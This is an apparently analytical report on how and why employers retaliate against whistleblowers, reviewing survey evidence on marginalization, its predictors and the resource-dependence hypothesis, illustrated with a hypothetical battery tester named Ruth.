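The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that informal marginalization is more common than formal retaliation as a whole. In MSPB's 1992 survey, 49 percent of those who perceived reprisal said that people shunned them, and 48 percent said they got a poor appraisal. INFORMS, a professional society that publishes research journals, summarized a study co-written by Marcia Miceli in which a poor appraisal was the most common form of retaliation, at 15 percent. Closer scrutiny of daily work came next, at 14 percent, followed by co-workers not socializing with the whistleblower, at 11 percent, and the withholding of information needed for the job, at 10 percent.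 The safest reading is that the common punishments are the ones a manager can impose alone and without much explanation, though some of these, like a bad appraisal, do go on file.

In Rothschild's sample, 69 percent of people who reported internally lost their jobs, and those who went to the press or a regulator lost theirs more often. This difference gives some support to the idea that employers marginalize ordinary internal critics but fire external ones. But most people in both groups lost their jobs, so the way Rothschild found them seems to have affected the dismissal rate more than whom they told. Marginalization could still have been at least as common as dismissal in her sample, because someone can be shunned for a year and then fired. Volunteers in Brown's 2008 study who suffered any reprisal faced an average of 6.7 different kinds.

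Managers cause most of the harm. In the same volunteer sample, 65 percent of those who suffered deliberate harm held one or more levels of management responsible and no co-workers, 25 percent blamed both, and 7 percent blamed only co-workers. Managers were involved in about three-quarters of the cases where co-workers retaliated. This may be because co-workers join in only when they sense that the boss allows it. Yet the managers and report-handling staff Brown asked tended to think co-workers were the bigger problem.

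### How marginalization works

Suppose Ruth, the battery tester, takes her warning about a fire risk past her manager to the company's safety office. The office confirms the risk and changes the test. Ruth keeps her job and her pay, and she still reports to the same manager, who is embarrassed.

Retaliation may begin with Ruth's reputation. Her manager tells other managers that she is hard to work with, or wonders aloud what she hoped to gain by speaking up. A quarter of Brown's volunteers said that people questioned their motives, and 30 percent said that someone undermined their authority.

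Colleagues then become careful about what they tell her. They stop copying her into emails about early test results, perhaps because they fear another report. Nobody has to order this, and some of them may not notice they are doing it.

Since Ruth no longer knows the latest results, she has less to say in planning meetings, and the organizer has a sensible reason to stop inviting her. When a new project comes up, her manager gives it to someone who has been at the meetings, along with its equipment budget and junior staff. Among the volunteers, 17 percent said someone withdrew resources essential to their work, and 15 percent said they got little or no work.

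Her year-end appraisal says, accurately, that she contributed little. If the company later has to cut a post, hers is an obvious choice.

Ruth's story is an illustration, since surveys record which harms people suffered but usually not their order. But it shows how marginalization can end in a dismissal that looks entirely fair, because each step creates an honest reason for the next. Brown (2019) similarly says that informal harm can precede or cause deliberate reprisals and make them easier to conceal. A handbook for corporate whistleblowers co-written by Maassarani lists isolating people, setting them up for failure and building a damaging record against them as separate tactics. All three can happen to someone in Ruth's position even if her manager planned only the first remark, as they do in her story.

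This kind of retaliation is hard for an employee to contest because, unlike a demotion or dismissal, it leaves no document with a date, a reason and a name. If Ruth is left off an email, she may not even learn that it was sent. If she does complain, each incident sounds petty on its own, and complaining about several adds to the impression that she is hard to work with. The responsibility is also spread across people who may each have done only one small thing.

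The law may not cover it either. US law protects federal employees from retaliatory "personnel actions", which include appraisals, transfers, pay decisions and any significant change in duties or working conditions. If Ruth worked for the government, her loss of projects might count as a significant change in duties. Being shunned by her co-workers would not count, even though shunning was the most common reprisal in MSPB's 2010 survey. Of the respondents who perceived a reprisal or a threat, 38 percent complained to higher management, 26 percent did nothing, and 4 percent filed an action with MSPB.

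Not every year like Ruth's involves retaliation. Brown (2019) warns that reporters can easily mistake a failure to look after them for a reprisal.

### Health and later careers

Many whistleblowers suffer even when nobody sets out to harm them. In Brown's 2008 volunteer sample, 31 percent reported a new or worse illness. Volunteers also rated how the experience had changed them, from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The average was 1.4 for trust in the organization and 1.7 for stress. Volunteers whom both managers and co-workers had treated well or the same as before averaged 2.4 on each, though they rated the change in their self-worth as slightly positive, at 3.2.

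From these answers Brown estimated that about 62 percent of all public-interest whistleblowers suffer some increase in stress and about 43 percent an extreme increase. The estimate assumes that well-treated people who volunteered were no more stressed than well-treated people who didn't. That is doubtful, since people who were still upset had more reason to volunteer, so the true shares are probably lower. Brown also had no measurement of people's stress before they reported. Brown notes that witnessing wrongdoing can be stressful in itself, and an employee who saw it and said nothing might have felt just as bad.

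Most whistleblowers don't seem to regret speaking up. About 90 percent of those who had reported wrongdoing in the Australian employee survey said they would do it again. The share fell to 59 percent among those treated badly by both managers and co-workers. But the survey would have missed people who had already left, and they may have the most to regret.

Much less is known about the effect on careers. Of the Australian volunteers, 16 percent said they were refused a reference or given a poor one. Many of the employees who exposed large US frauds reported having to move to another industry, and often to another town to escape harassment. A few became rich under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of money recovered for the government, which paid out $35 million, $35 million and $70 million in three of the fraud cases. None of these studies tracked whistleblowers alongside similar colleagues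 who kept quiet, so the typical effect on a career is unknown.

Two Australian cases that Brown describes in the 2019 report show how widely outcomes can vary. Dennis Gentilin was a junior employee on National Australia Bank's currency options desk when he told a senior manager that colleagues were misreporting trades. The manager did nothing. Gentilin kept quiet for about a year and then raised it again, shortly before the bank discovered losses of $360 million. Everyone associated with the misreporting resigned or was dismissed, so he never had to work with them again. He stayed at the bank for another 12 years, leading a sales desk and later working in group strategy. He thinks he was partly lucky, but also credits leaders who kept offering him opportunities.

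Sally McDow, a divisional head of compliance at a large energy company, told her superiors that other managers had asked her to falsify audit findings about the risk of breaking environmental and other laws. By her account, the company first assigned the matter to someone in human resources with no engineering or legal training, who dismissed her concerns, but outside experts later substantiated most of them. The company terminated her employment. She took legal action for reprisal, and the company settled in 2017 after 18 months. The settlement doesn't establish why the company let her go. She now works as a consultant on governance and risk.

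## Which circumstances make retaliation more likely?

People who report wrongdoing are more likely to suffer retaliation when the wrongdoing is serious, when they report it outside the organization, and when they have little support from managers. Their age, sex, rank and length of service are less consistent predictors. Most of this evidence is correlational, and it is hard to tell whether external reporting provokes retaliation or results from it.

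Near and Miceli proposed a theory of retaliation in 1985 and published *Retaliation Against Whistle-Blowers*, a paper on the predictors and effects of retaliation, a year later. They acknowledged that nobody knew which kinds of retaliation matter most to whistleblowers. Researchers have usually dealt with this by giving every kind equal weight and adding them up, according to Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017) in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*. On that scale, a month of silence from colleagues can count as much as a demotion, so a circumstance that predicts "more retaliation" may not predict the kind an employee fears most. As late as 2011, Sumanth, Mayer and Kay wrote in *Why good guys finish last* that there was relatively little work on the conditions under which retaliation occurs.

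### The setting and the person

*Whistleblower mistreatment*, Brown and Olsen's 2008 chapter in the Australian public-sector study, summarizes a 1999 study of US federal employees by Miceli and colleagues. In the US study, whistleblowers who suffered retaliation did not reliably differ from those who did not in age, sex, race, pay or length of service. They felt less supported by managers and supervisors, though not by co-workers, and were more likely to have used external channels. The seriousness of the wrongdoing also predicted retaliation fairly consistently.

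Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) found a similar pattern in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, a meta-analysis that pooled 193 correlations from earlier studies, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. They concluded that features of the setting might predict retaliation best, and they found more retaliation against people who reported outside their organization. The meta-analysis's totals also include studies of who reports wrongdoing and who says they would, so each result on retaliation is based on fewer people.

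Brown and Olsen's own, more detailed analysis started with 913 Australian officials who had reported public-interest wrongdoing, about 490 of whom gave enough information for each calculation. It used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each circumstance was associated with bad treatment, holding the others constant. The table shows the results as odds ratios, with a dash where a circumstance was not a significant predictor.

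| Circumstance | Odds ratio, bad treatment by managers | Odds ratio, bad treatment by co-workers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation went outside the organization | 4.65 | – |
| Investigation led to no improvement | 4.11 | 3.23 |
| Wrongdoing was aimed at the whistleblower | 3.52 | – |
| A wrongdoer was senior to the whistleblower | 2.72 | – |
| Wrongdoing seemed serious | 1.80 | 3.49 |
| Wrongdoing was frequent | 1.48 | – |
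| More than one wrongdoer | – | 2.77 |
| Work group of fewer than 20 people | – | 2.12 |

An odds ratio of 4.65 means that the odds of bad treatment are 4.65 times as high, not the probability. Suppose managers mistreat 10 of every 100 whistleblowers whose cases stay inside the organization. The odds are then 10 to 90, and multiplying them by 4.65 gives about 34 in 100 for similar whistleblowers whose cases go outside. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.35 to 9.20, which in this example means 21 to 51 in 100.

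Brown and Olsen found that co-workers resented serious complaints more than petty ones. This surprised them a little, since co-workers might be more likely to agree with the accused that a petty matter should not have been reported. They suggest that serious allegations have worse consequences for the people accused. Part of the effect may also be that serious allegations tend to concern practices the organization depends on more. But the whistleblowers rated the seriousness themselves, after the event, and someone who has suffered for a report has reason to think it concerned something important.

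The other predictor of bad treatment by both managers and co-workers is an investigation that changes nothing. Brown and Olsen think that a whistleblower without some official vindication becomes "fair game". Disappointed whistleblowers might instead be counting the failure itself as bad treatment, but Brown and Olsen doubt that this explains much, because the pattern also holds for co-workers, who don't control investigations. If they are right, Ruth, the battery tester, is in more danger when the safety office finds her fire warning unproven than when it confirms the risk, even if her grounds were equally good in both cases.

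### Support from managers and colleagues

In *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008) found that lack of support from others at a large US base was the only circumstance that predicted more perceived retaliation for both men and women. The base had 9,900 staff, two-thirds of them civilians. Of the 3,288 who answered the survey, 37 percent, or about 1,200, had observed wrongdoing in the previous year. The researchers used structural equation modeling, which estimates several linked relationships at once.

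Part of this link may arise because the measures of support and retaliation overlap. If Ruth's colleagues stop speaking to her after her report, that counts as both lost support and ostracism. A better test would measure support before anyone makes a report.

Brown and Olsen surveyed about 210 Australian whistleblowers, all volunteers, on how much support they had expected and how people then treated them. For co-workers, the correlation between expected support and bad treatment was −0.375. If expectations and treatment both follow a bell curve, about 62 of every 100 volunteers who expected less support than most would be in the worse-treated half of the sample, compared with 38 of every 100 who expected more. Expectations were therefore informative but far from reliable.

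The correlation between how whistleblowers expected their managers to treat them and how those managers did treat them was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Employees see their co-workers every day, but they may not know that a manager was involved in the wrongdoing, or had known about it for months and let it continue. The volunteers recalled their expectations afterwards, so bad treatment could have distorted their memories. But that would tend to make badly treated people remember having expected trouble, and no such pattern appears for managers.

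### Sex and rank

At the US base, women perceived more retaliation than men. Men perceived more of it if they had little power in the organization, while women perceived more if the wrongdoing was serious or affected them directly. Women's own power made no significant difference, and Miceli said in the summary by INFORMS that even women with significant power weren't protected.

The kind of wrongdoing reported might explain some of this. The survey covered sexual harassment and illegal discrimination as well as theft and waste. If women more often reported offenses against themselves, they would more often have accused somebody with a personal reason to retaliate. In the Australian data, whistleblowers who reported wrongdoing aimed at themselves had much higher odds of bad treatment by managers, whoever they were. The survey also covered only one workplace, part of it military. Neither the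 1999 study of federal employees nor Brown and Olsen's regressions identified sex as a predictor.

Later research supports the idea that rank protects men more than women. Whistleblower Network News' *Research points to gender disparities in whistleblower retaliation* describes work by Kundro and Rothbard on reactions to a "Kate" or a "Kevin" who raises a moral objection. High-ranking women faced more retaliation than men of similar rank. The gap closed when the objector presented the objection as a concern for the company's interests.

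Seniority protects employees less than one might expect, even when men and women are considered together. Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied callers to Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises whistleblowers. They examined how management responded the first time each caller raised a concern, in the 331 cases where the charity's notes recorded a response. Employers had dismissed 35 percent of the 65 managers and 23 percent of the 39 unskilled workers, though the unskilled workers more often suffered retaliation short of dismissal. Three of the seven executives received support, a higher share than in any other group, but seven people are too few to show much. By contrast, a 2014 review by Smith, which Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite, concluded that senior employees are less likely to suffer retaliation.

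These results are easier to reconcile if retaliation depends on the whistleblower's rank relative to the accused. In the Australian data, people who accused someone more senior had 2.7 times the odds of being treated badly by managers. In the British sample, 72 percent of the alleged wrongdoers outranked the caller. A division head who accuses a board member would then be in much the same position as a technician who accuses a division head, as Emerson's theory of power would suggest. Rank also differs from value to the employer. Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982), in *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, found more retaliation against people whose age, experience or education made them valuable.

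### Anonymity

An employer can't single out a whistleblower it can't identify, but most whistleblowers have much weaker protection than full anonymity. Among the Australian officials whom managers and co-workers treated well or the same as before, 83 percent said that nobody, or only a few people, knew they had reported, compared with 63 percent of those treated badly. Secrecy no longer made a significant difference once Brown and Olsen accounted for other circumstances. One likely reason is that the few people who know usually include those with the most cause to be angry.

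Many employees have also identified themselves before anyone offers them anonymity. In the British cases, 66 callers had most recently raised their concern through a specialist channel such as a hotline, an audit team or a compliance office, but only 12 of them had raised it nowhere else. Most of the others had already told a line manager or someone higher up, who could easily guess who had made the complaint. Ruth would have the same problem if she called a confidential hotline a week after warning her manager about the fire.

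### Does going outside cause retaliation, or follow from it?

A survey that asks only whether employees reported externally and whether they suffered retaliation doesn't show which came first. Suppose Ruth takes her warning to a safety regulator, and her company then dismisses her. Suppose instead that her manager first cuts her out of meetings and moves her to a team with no budget, and she then calls the regulator. Ruth would answer yes to both questions in either case, but her external report could have caused the retaliation only in the first.

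The second version seems to be common. According to *How do officials report?* (Donkin, Smith and Brown, 2008), another chapter of the Australian study, most officials who reported externally had tried internally first. Vandekerckhove and Phillips report that 97 percent of the whistleblowing in the study started inside the organization and 90 percent stayed there. Brown and Olsen therefore presume that in most cases external reporting came after reprisals or conflict had begun, and may then have made them worse.

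Smith suggests that employees who go outside straight away may suffer because they ignored the proper channels. Smith also suggests that employees who go outside later often do so because the internal handling of their case has already gone badly, so the retaliation would probably have continued whatever they did next.

To separate the two, researchers need a dated record of each person's reports, who received them, and each harm that followed. They also need to compare people who reported outside their organization with people who raised a concern equally often but only internally. Vandekerckhove and Phillips came close to this. They used the advisers' notes to trace 868 cases from 2009 and 2010 in which a caller had raised a concern at least once, and recorded what happened after each attempt.

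The share of concerns that went to an outsider rose from 9 percent at the first attempt to 24 percent at the second and 36 percent at the third. Where the notes recorded management's response, management dismissed the caller in 29 percent of cases after the first attempt, 37 percent after the second and 44 percent after the third. If no callers without a recorded response lost their jobs, the dismissal rates among everyone who made each attempt were about 11, 16 and 18 percent.

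Persistence and going outside rose together, so those figures alone can't show which was the problem. Comparing people at the same attempt is more useful. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found no clear sign that those who went to a regulator fared worse than those who went elsewhere. The only significant difference was that callers who turned to some other outside body at the third attempt suffered less dismissal and formal retaliation. That result comes from only 58 cases, and the researchers had no explanation for why it would appear so late. Few callers went outside early on, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. People also tend to call an advice line when their reports have gone badly.

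Other studies show that retaliation can drive people to report outside their organization. Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers and found that many had raised a concern twice internally before they considered going to an outside authority. Management's attempts to discredit or punish them often turned a worried employee into a "persistent resister". At the US base, women who perceived retaliation were more likely to decide to blow the whistle again through external channels, though men were not. A one-time survey can't fully establish which came first there either. Dworkin and Baucus analyzed 33 legal cases in which employers had fired whistleblowers, and found that employers tended to fire internal reporters at once and external reporters after a while. Everyone in that sample had been fired, so it can't show whether going outside makes dismissal more likely.

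Much of the link between external reporting and retaliation therefore probably reflects conflicts that began inside the organization, so the rise from 10 to 34 in 100 doesn't show how much calling a regulator would add to Ruth's risk. There is also no good evidence that calling would add no risk, especially if she called before telling anyone at work. She would also have to weigh the chance of success. Among callers whose second attempt had a known outcome, 59 percent of the 32 who went to a regulator said that the wrongdoing had stopped or that they had high hopes of an investigation, compared with 13 percent of the 113 who went to higher management.

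### Why studies of intentions mislead

Real whistleblowers are hard to find, so many researchers describe an imaginary case of wrongdoing and ask people whether they would report it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly linked to these intentions than to actual reporting. The data on intentions and actual reporting came from different studies with different designs, which weakens the comparison.

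In *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia about both actual and hypothetical reporting. Almost a fifth had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the rest to imagine such a case and rate how likely they would be to report it. Of the 233 people who had faced a real decision, about 42 percent had reported, which is an average of 2.70 on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Those who only imagined the case rated their likelihood of reporting at 3.35 on average.

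Fear also mattered more in real cases. Each extra point of fear, on a five-point scale, lowered actual reporting by 0.32 points, equivalent to a fall of 8 percentage points in the share who reported, but lowered the stated likelihood of reporting in imagined cases by only 0.08 points. The true gap is probably smaller than fourfold. People with a real case could only score 1 or 5, which inflates the effect, and after correcting for the wider spread of their answers, it is a little over twice as large as in imagined cases. When Oelrich kept only the most definite answers to the imagined case, the gap was no longer significant. People who had kept silent may also have exaggerated their past fears to justify it. His measure of fear included doubts about whether anyone would investigate properly, so it partly reflects pessimism about results.

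Oelrich concludes that intention studies usually identify the right influences on reporting but get their strength wrong. That makes it reasonable to use them to study who will speak up. For example, the University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts* describes a survey at a multinational company in which employees said they would be more likely to report if they thought both their boss and their co-workers were ethical. Mayer, one of the researchers, said people stay silent mainly because they think reporting is futile or fear retaliation. These findings are useful to employers, but they can't show how ethical bosses treat the people who do report.

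The circumstances that encourage reporting can also make it dangerous. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 randomly chosen employees of 15 organizations. Employees who saw wrongdoing were more likely to have reported it if it was serious and they had convincing evidence. Retaliation is also most often associated with serious wrongdoing, so a strong intention to report suggests a higher risk of retaliation.

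People are also poor at predicting how they will react to retaliation. In an experiment with imaginary cases, Israeli nurses said they would be less willing to report wrongdoing at each step from speaking to the wrongdoer up to contacting the press. Yet Rothschild and Miethe found that retaliation convinced many real whistleblowers that they were right and made them more determined to continue.

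## Does an organization retaliate more when it depends on the practice being challenged?

Several studies suggest that organizations retaliate more when they depend on the practice an employee challenges, but the results are inconsistent and the measures of dependence are poor. Researchers have usually relied on the whistleblower's view of how much the organization needed the practice, or have used the seriousness of the wrongdoing as a stand-in. Some retaliation that fits this explanation could equally come from managers who feel accused and want to defend themselves.

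### The argument

Near and Miceli proposed in 1985 that an organization highly dependent on wrongdoing is more likely to refuse to stop it and to punish whoever reports it. An organization is more dependent when the practice is critical to its survival and when it has no other way to get the same result. Their example is a multinational that has to bribe local officials before it can run sales offices in a country. The company can give up the bribes if it finds a legal substitute, such as jobs for the officials' children (which might well count as bribery today), but it will resist stopping if it can't find one.

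The argument has four premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

1. The organization gains something from the practice that it could not easily get another way.
2. The complaint threatens that gain.
3. Silencing the complainant costs less than changing the practice.
4. The people who decide how to treat the complainant act on that comparison.

The first premise comes from resource-dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik developed in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) to explain how outside constraints shape what organizations do. An organization needs materials, money, information and staff. Other parties control many of these and make demands in return, and managers have to meet enough of those demands for the organization to survive. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) calls the theory arguably the most comprehensive of its generation. The theory takes the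 idea of power from Emerson's power-dependence theory and applies it to organizations and their surroundings. In the bribery example, the company depends on the officials because they control access to the market, so an employee who objects to the bribes faces the officials' power as well as her boss's. Near and Miceli also cite a 1975 study by Staw and Szwajkowski, which found that organizations were more likely to break the law when their environments offered them few resources.

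The third premise is often true because much retaliation requires little sacrifice from the employer. In *Killing the Messenger*, a dissertation that reviews this research, Greenwood (2011) describes four stages of retaliation that O'Day set out in 1974: the organization belittles the complaint, isolates the complainant, attacks her character and finally expels her. The first two stages require almost no sacrifice from the employer.

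Even so, retaliation can backfire, and a simple formula shows why that matters. Let *L* be what the organization would lose by giving up the practice for the best alternative. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the complaint ends the practice if the employer leaves the complainant alone, *p*₁ the chance if it retaliates, and *C* the cost of retaliating. Retaliation then pays when

*L* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *C*

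Suppose Ruth, the battery tester, works for a company that would lose $2 million by postponing the endurance test she has warned about. Her warning has a 30 percent chance of forcing a postponement. If sidelining her cuts that chance to 10 percent, it saves the company $400,000 on average, or $4 million if a postponement would lose the company $20 million. But if Ruth responds by calling a safety regulator, the chance of a postponement might rise to 40 percent. Sidelining her then loses the company $200,000 on average, or $2 million if a postponement would lose it $20 million, before counting the cost of sidelining her. Greater dependence on the test therefore makes retaliation more attractive only if retaliation lowers the chance of a postponement, and gives the company more reason to leave Ruth alone if retaliation raises it.

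Retaliation sometimes backfires. Miceli, Near and Dworkin write in *A Word to the Wise* (2009) that threats of retaliation fail to discourage many whistleblowers and encourage some to go to the media or other outsiders. They add that redesigning an unsafe product is often cheaper than recalling it and paying for lawsuits. Near and Miceli had similarly argued in their original proposal that a company may halt production after learning from an employee that its product could injure people, because the lawsuits that would follow public exposure make the practice too expensive to keep. In the formula, *L* would then be zero or negative, since the company would be better off without the practice.

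### What the surveys found

The earliest large test was Miceli and Near's 1985 survey of 15 US federal departments and agencies. When the organization appeared to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation, whistleblowers were more likely to report it to someone outside. This fits the hypothesis, because an employee who thinks her agency relies on a practice has little reason to expect her superiors to end it.

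However, that result concerns where people took their reports and gives little evidence about whether anyone then punished them. The measure of dependence is also a problem because, according to Greenwood, it consisted of numerous acts of wrongdoing together with threats of retaliation. An organization that threatens people would therefore score as more dependent, so part of the link between dependence and retaliation is built into the measure.

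Near, Ryan and Miceli (1995) looked at retaliation directly, comparing federal surveys from 1980, 1983 and 1992. They treated the seriousness of the wrongdoing, measured by its dollar value and frequency, as a sign that the agency depended on it. Greenwood reports that seriousness predicted retaliation in the 1980 survey but not in the other two. When Miceli and colleagues reanalyzed the same surveys in 1999 with a different form of regression, seriousness predicted retaliation only in 1983. Because the result changes with the survey and the statistical method, it is weak evidence that agencies retaliate more when they depend on the wrongdoing. In the 1995 analysis, only lack of support from supervisors and lack of support from management predicted retaliation in all three surveys.

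Rehg and colleagues found clearer support in 2004. The more an organization depended on the wrongdoing, the more retaliation whistleblowers faced, though supervisors and people whose job included reporting wrongdoing faced less retaliation. External reporting was also more common when dependence was greater, as it had been in 1985. The seriousness of the wrongdoing also predicted retaliation. They measured seriousness by how material and entrenched the wrongdoing was and how many groups it harmed.

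The evidence is somewhat better for the other half of Near and Miceli's proposal, that organizations refuse to change when they depend on the practice being challenged. Greenwood describes two studies, from 1990 and 1992, in which whistleblowers were less likely to stop wrongdoing that had gone on for a long time. The researchers took long duration as a sign that the organization depended on the wrongdoing. Perry, who carried out the 1992 study, also found that organizations were less likely to change when the complaint required a bigger change.

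This may explain some of the retaliation too. In the Australian survey described in the previous section, whistleblowers had about four times the odds of bad treatment by managers when an investigation led to no improvement. An organization that refuses to give up a valuable practice could therefore leave the whistleblower unvindicated and exposed without meaning to punish anyone. Dependence would then be linked to retaliation even though nobody retaliated to protect the practice.

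### The internal auditors

Miceli and Near's 1994 study of directors of internal auditing tested the hypothesis in private companies, where it is easier to say what an organization gains from the practice being challenged. Retaliation was rare, which makes its causes harder to study. The 8 percent rate mentioned earlier comes from *Whistle blowers face retaliation*, a news summary that appears to describe the same research, and amounts to only about 39 people.

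Miceli and Near addressed this with a case-control design, which epidemiologists use to study rare diseases. They compared auditors who suffered retaliation (the cases) with similar auditors who didn't (the controls).

Suppose, for example, that 40 auditors suffered retaliation and 450 did not, and that 24 of the 40 and 135 of the 450 believed that stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company. The odds of retaliation are 24 to 135 among auditors who believed this and 16 to 315 among the rest, so the odds ratio is 3.5. If a researcher questioned all 40 who suffered retaliation but only 40 randomly chosen controls from the other 450, she would expect 12 of the controls to hold the belief. The odds would then be 24 to 12 and 16 to 28, and the ratio would still be 3.5. She could estimate how strongly the belief is associated with retaliation by questioning 80 people instead of 490, though less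 precisely. She could not use her sample to estimate how common retaliation is, because two-thirds of the believers in it suffered retaliation, compared with 15 percent of the believers among all 490 auditors.

In the real study, retaliation was more likely when the whistleblower thought that stopping the wrongdoing would harm the organization. According to the news summary, it was also more likely when the wrongdoing harmed the general public. The first finding is the most direct support for the hypothesis among these surveys because it concerns what the organization stood to lose, not just how bad the wrongdoing was.

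Most of the auditors' cases involved waste of company resources, embezzlement, or employees taking bribes or kickbacks. A company usually gains by ending these, so the hypothesis predicts little retaliation. The low rate of 8 percent fits that prediction, though the auditors' duty to report could also explain it.

### What the measures miss

The auditors themselves judged how stopping the wrongdoing would affect the company, and they already knew how the company had treated them. An auditor whose employer punished her has good reason to wonder why, and a natural explanation is that the company depended on the wrongdoing. An auditor who wasn't punished may never have thought about it. Epidemiologists call this recall bias, and it can produce an association where none exists.

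Seriousness is an even worse measure of dependence, because it doesn't distinguish between money the organization gains and money it loses. A study that measures seriousness in dollars would score a bookkeeper's theft of $5 million the same as a sales team's overcharging customers by $5 million, even though the employer is the victim of the theft and depends on the overcharging. Such a study could find no link between dependence and retaliation even if there were a strong one. This might be one reason the federal results are so erratic. Government agencies also don't make profits, so it is often unclear what they would gain from waste or favoritism.

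Frequency and duration are also imperfect measures of dependence, because a practice may last for years either because it brings in money or because people have stopped noticing that it is wrong. Miceli and colleagues warn that organizational cultures can make wrongdoing seem normal and legitimate, and that such cultures are very hard to dismantle. Employees in such a culture might retaliate against a critic even if the practice were worth nothing to their employer.

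Near and Miceli also noted that an employee who believes her organization depends on the wrongdoing may decide that reporting it is pointless. The most dependent organizations would then have fewer whistleblowers, and those who did come forward might be unusually determined or have unusually strong evidence. Comparing them with whistleblowers elsewhere would mix up the effect of dependence with the effects of determination and evidence.

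Fraud, safety and health care cases offer better measures of dependence, because someone other than the whistleblower often estimates how much money was at stake. When the US government recovers money from a company that defrauded it, the settlement gives a rough idea of what the practice was worth, and a researcher could divide it by the company's revenue. A manufacturer's own estimate of the cost of a recall would show how much money a safety warning put at risk, and a hospital's billing records would show how much it earned from a disputed procedure. All of these figures are imperfect. Settlements, for example, reflect bargaining and cover only frauds that the government pursued.

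The large US corporate frauds of 1996 to 2004, discussed earlier, suggest but don't establish that organizations retaliate more when they depend on the practice being challenged. Most big frauds of this kind make the company look healthier than it is, and exposure can ruin it. Of the identified employees who exposed these frauds, 82 percent lost their jobs or faced other serious consequences at work, ten times the rate of retaliation among the auditors. Dependence could explain part of that gap, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. The auditors came from a survey, while the fraud cases were famous enough for researchers to find, and most of the auditors' reports never became public scandals.

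Even when an organization's dependence seems obvious, it can be hard to say exactly what it depends on. Jeffrey Wigand was vice president of research and development at the tobacco company Brown and Williamson from 1989 to 1993. According to a book chapter titled *The Insider*, he tried to develop a safer cigarette and met "stunning resistance" when he recommended removing cancer-causing additives. A tobacco company depends completely on selling tobacco, but Wigand wasn't asking it to stop. Managers could have seen his recommendation as a challenge only to additives, which the company could perhaps have replaced, or as a challenge to the whole business, since advertising a safer cigarette means admitting that the company's others are less safe. The hypothesis predicts much more retaliation if they saw it the second way.

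### Emotion and self-justification

Sumanth and colleagues wrote in 2011 that scholars had mostly explained retaliation by differences in power and resource dependence. They thought this left out the psychology of the person who retaliates. They present their theoretical account as an addition to the older explanation, but it can also serve as a rival, because it allows for retaliation where nobody has anything material to protect.

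Sumanth and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. Ruth's manager might decide that she only wants attention, so freezing her out isn't really unfair. The other is moral emotion, such as anger or contempt toward someone who seems disloyal. Threats to a person's ego, group or wider system trigger both. The idea of a threat to the wider system comes from system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see the arrangements they live under as fair, sometimes even when those arrangements work against them. That would explain what Sumanth and colleagues call "seemingly paradoxical" retaliation, such as technicians shunning Ruth for trying to protect them from a fire.

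Some evidence fits this account better than it fits dependence. In the experiment mentioned earlier, 451 participants worked on a group project by online chat while a fake participant, "Kate" or "Kevin", objected to the task on moral grounds. Kate got more backlash than Kevin for identical words, according to Whistleblower Network News. The group would have lost as much by listening to Kevin as to Kate, so dependence can't explain the difference.

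Similarly, in the survey of internal auditors, whistleblowers who tried to stay anonymous but were later identified may have been more likely to suffer retaliation than those who complained openly. Miceli, one of the researchers who proposed the dependence hypothesis, suggested that managers see them as cowardly traitors and doubt their loyalty. That explanation is based on emotion, and it is hard to see why a secret complaint would threaten the company's income more than an open one.

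These reactions depend heavily on guesses about the whistleblower's motives. Brotzeller (2025) points out that people can't observe why someone blew the whistle, so they infer a motive to make sense of what happened. A manager whose bonus is at risk may find it easier to infer a bad one. If so, the two accounts describe steps in the same process, in which dependence gives people a reason to want the complaint to be false and self-justification lets them punish the complainant without feeling guilty.

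### How to tell the accounts apart

The accounts differ most clearly when the organization would gain by ending the practice. If an employee reports a colleague for stealing from the employer, the dependence hypothesis predicts thanks, or at least no punishment. Sumanth and colleagues' account predicts retaliation if the report makes the employee's boss look negligent. A researcher could compare how often retaliation followed reports of such theft that did and didn't embarrass the boss.

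Timing should also help distinguish calculated retaliation from anger. Once a company has ended a practice for good, it has nothing to gain by retaliating to protect it, so that kind of retaliation should stop, while anger may last much longer. This test isn't decisive, because the company might still calculate that punishing the critic will deter others from challenging other practices it depends on.

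An experiment could separate dependence from self-justification more cleanly. A researcher could ask managers to recommend a bonus for an employee who has objected to a practice, and randomly vary two details in the employee's file: whether the practice earns the company $100,000 or $10 million a year, and whether the objection blames the manager or an outside supplier. If only the money changes the recommended bonus, that supports dependence. If only the blame changes it, that supports self-justification. If the money matters only when the objection also blames the manager, both contribute. The managers' own pay wouldn't depend on the practice, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of dependence.

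Sudden changes in a practice's value to an organization would also be worth studying. If a company loses the contract for which it was cutting corners, and managers then start treating critics of the practice better, dependence is the more likely explanation for the earlier retaliation.

### The organization or the manager

The person who retaliates may depend on a practice that the organization would be better off without. Suppose Ruth's manager promised to finish the endurance test by June and will lose a promotion if he doesn't. The company might gladly accept a month's delay to avoid a fire, so *L* is large for him but close to zero or even negative for the company. He also bears little of *C*, since the company would pay the legal costs if Ruth sued, so he can gain from retaliating even when the company loses.

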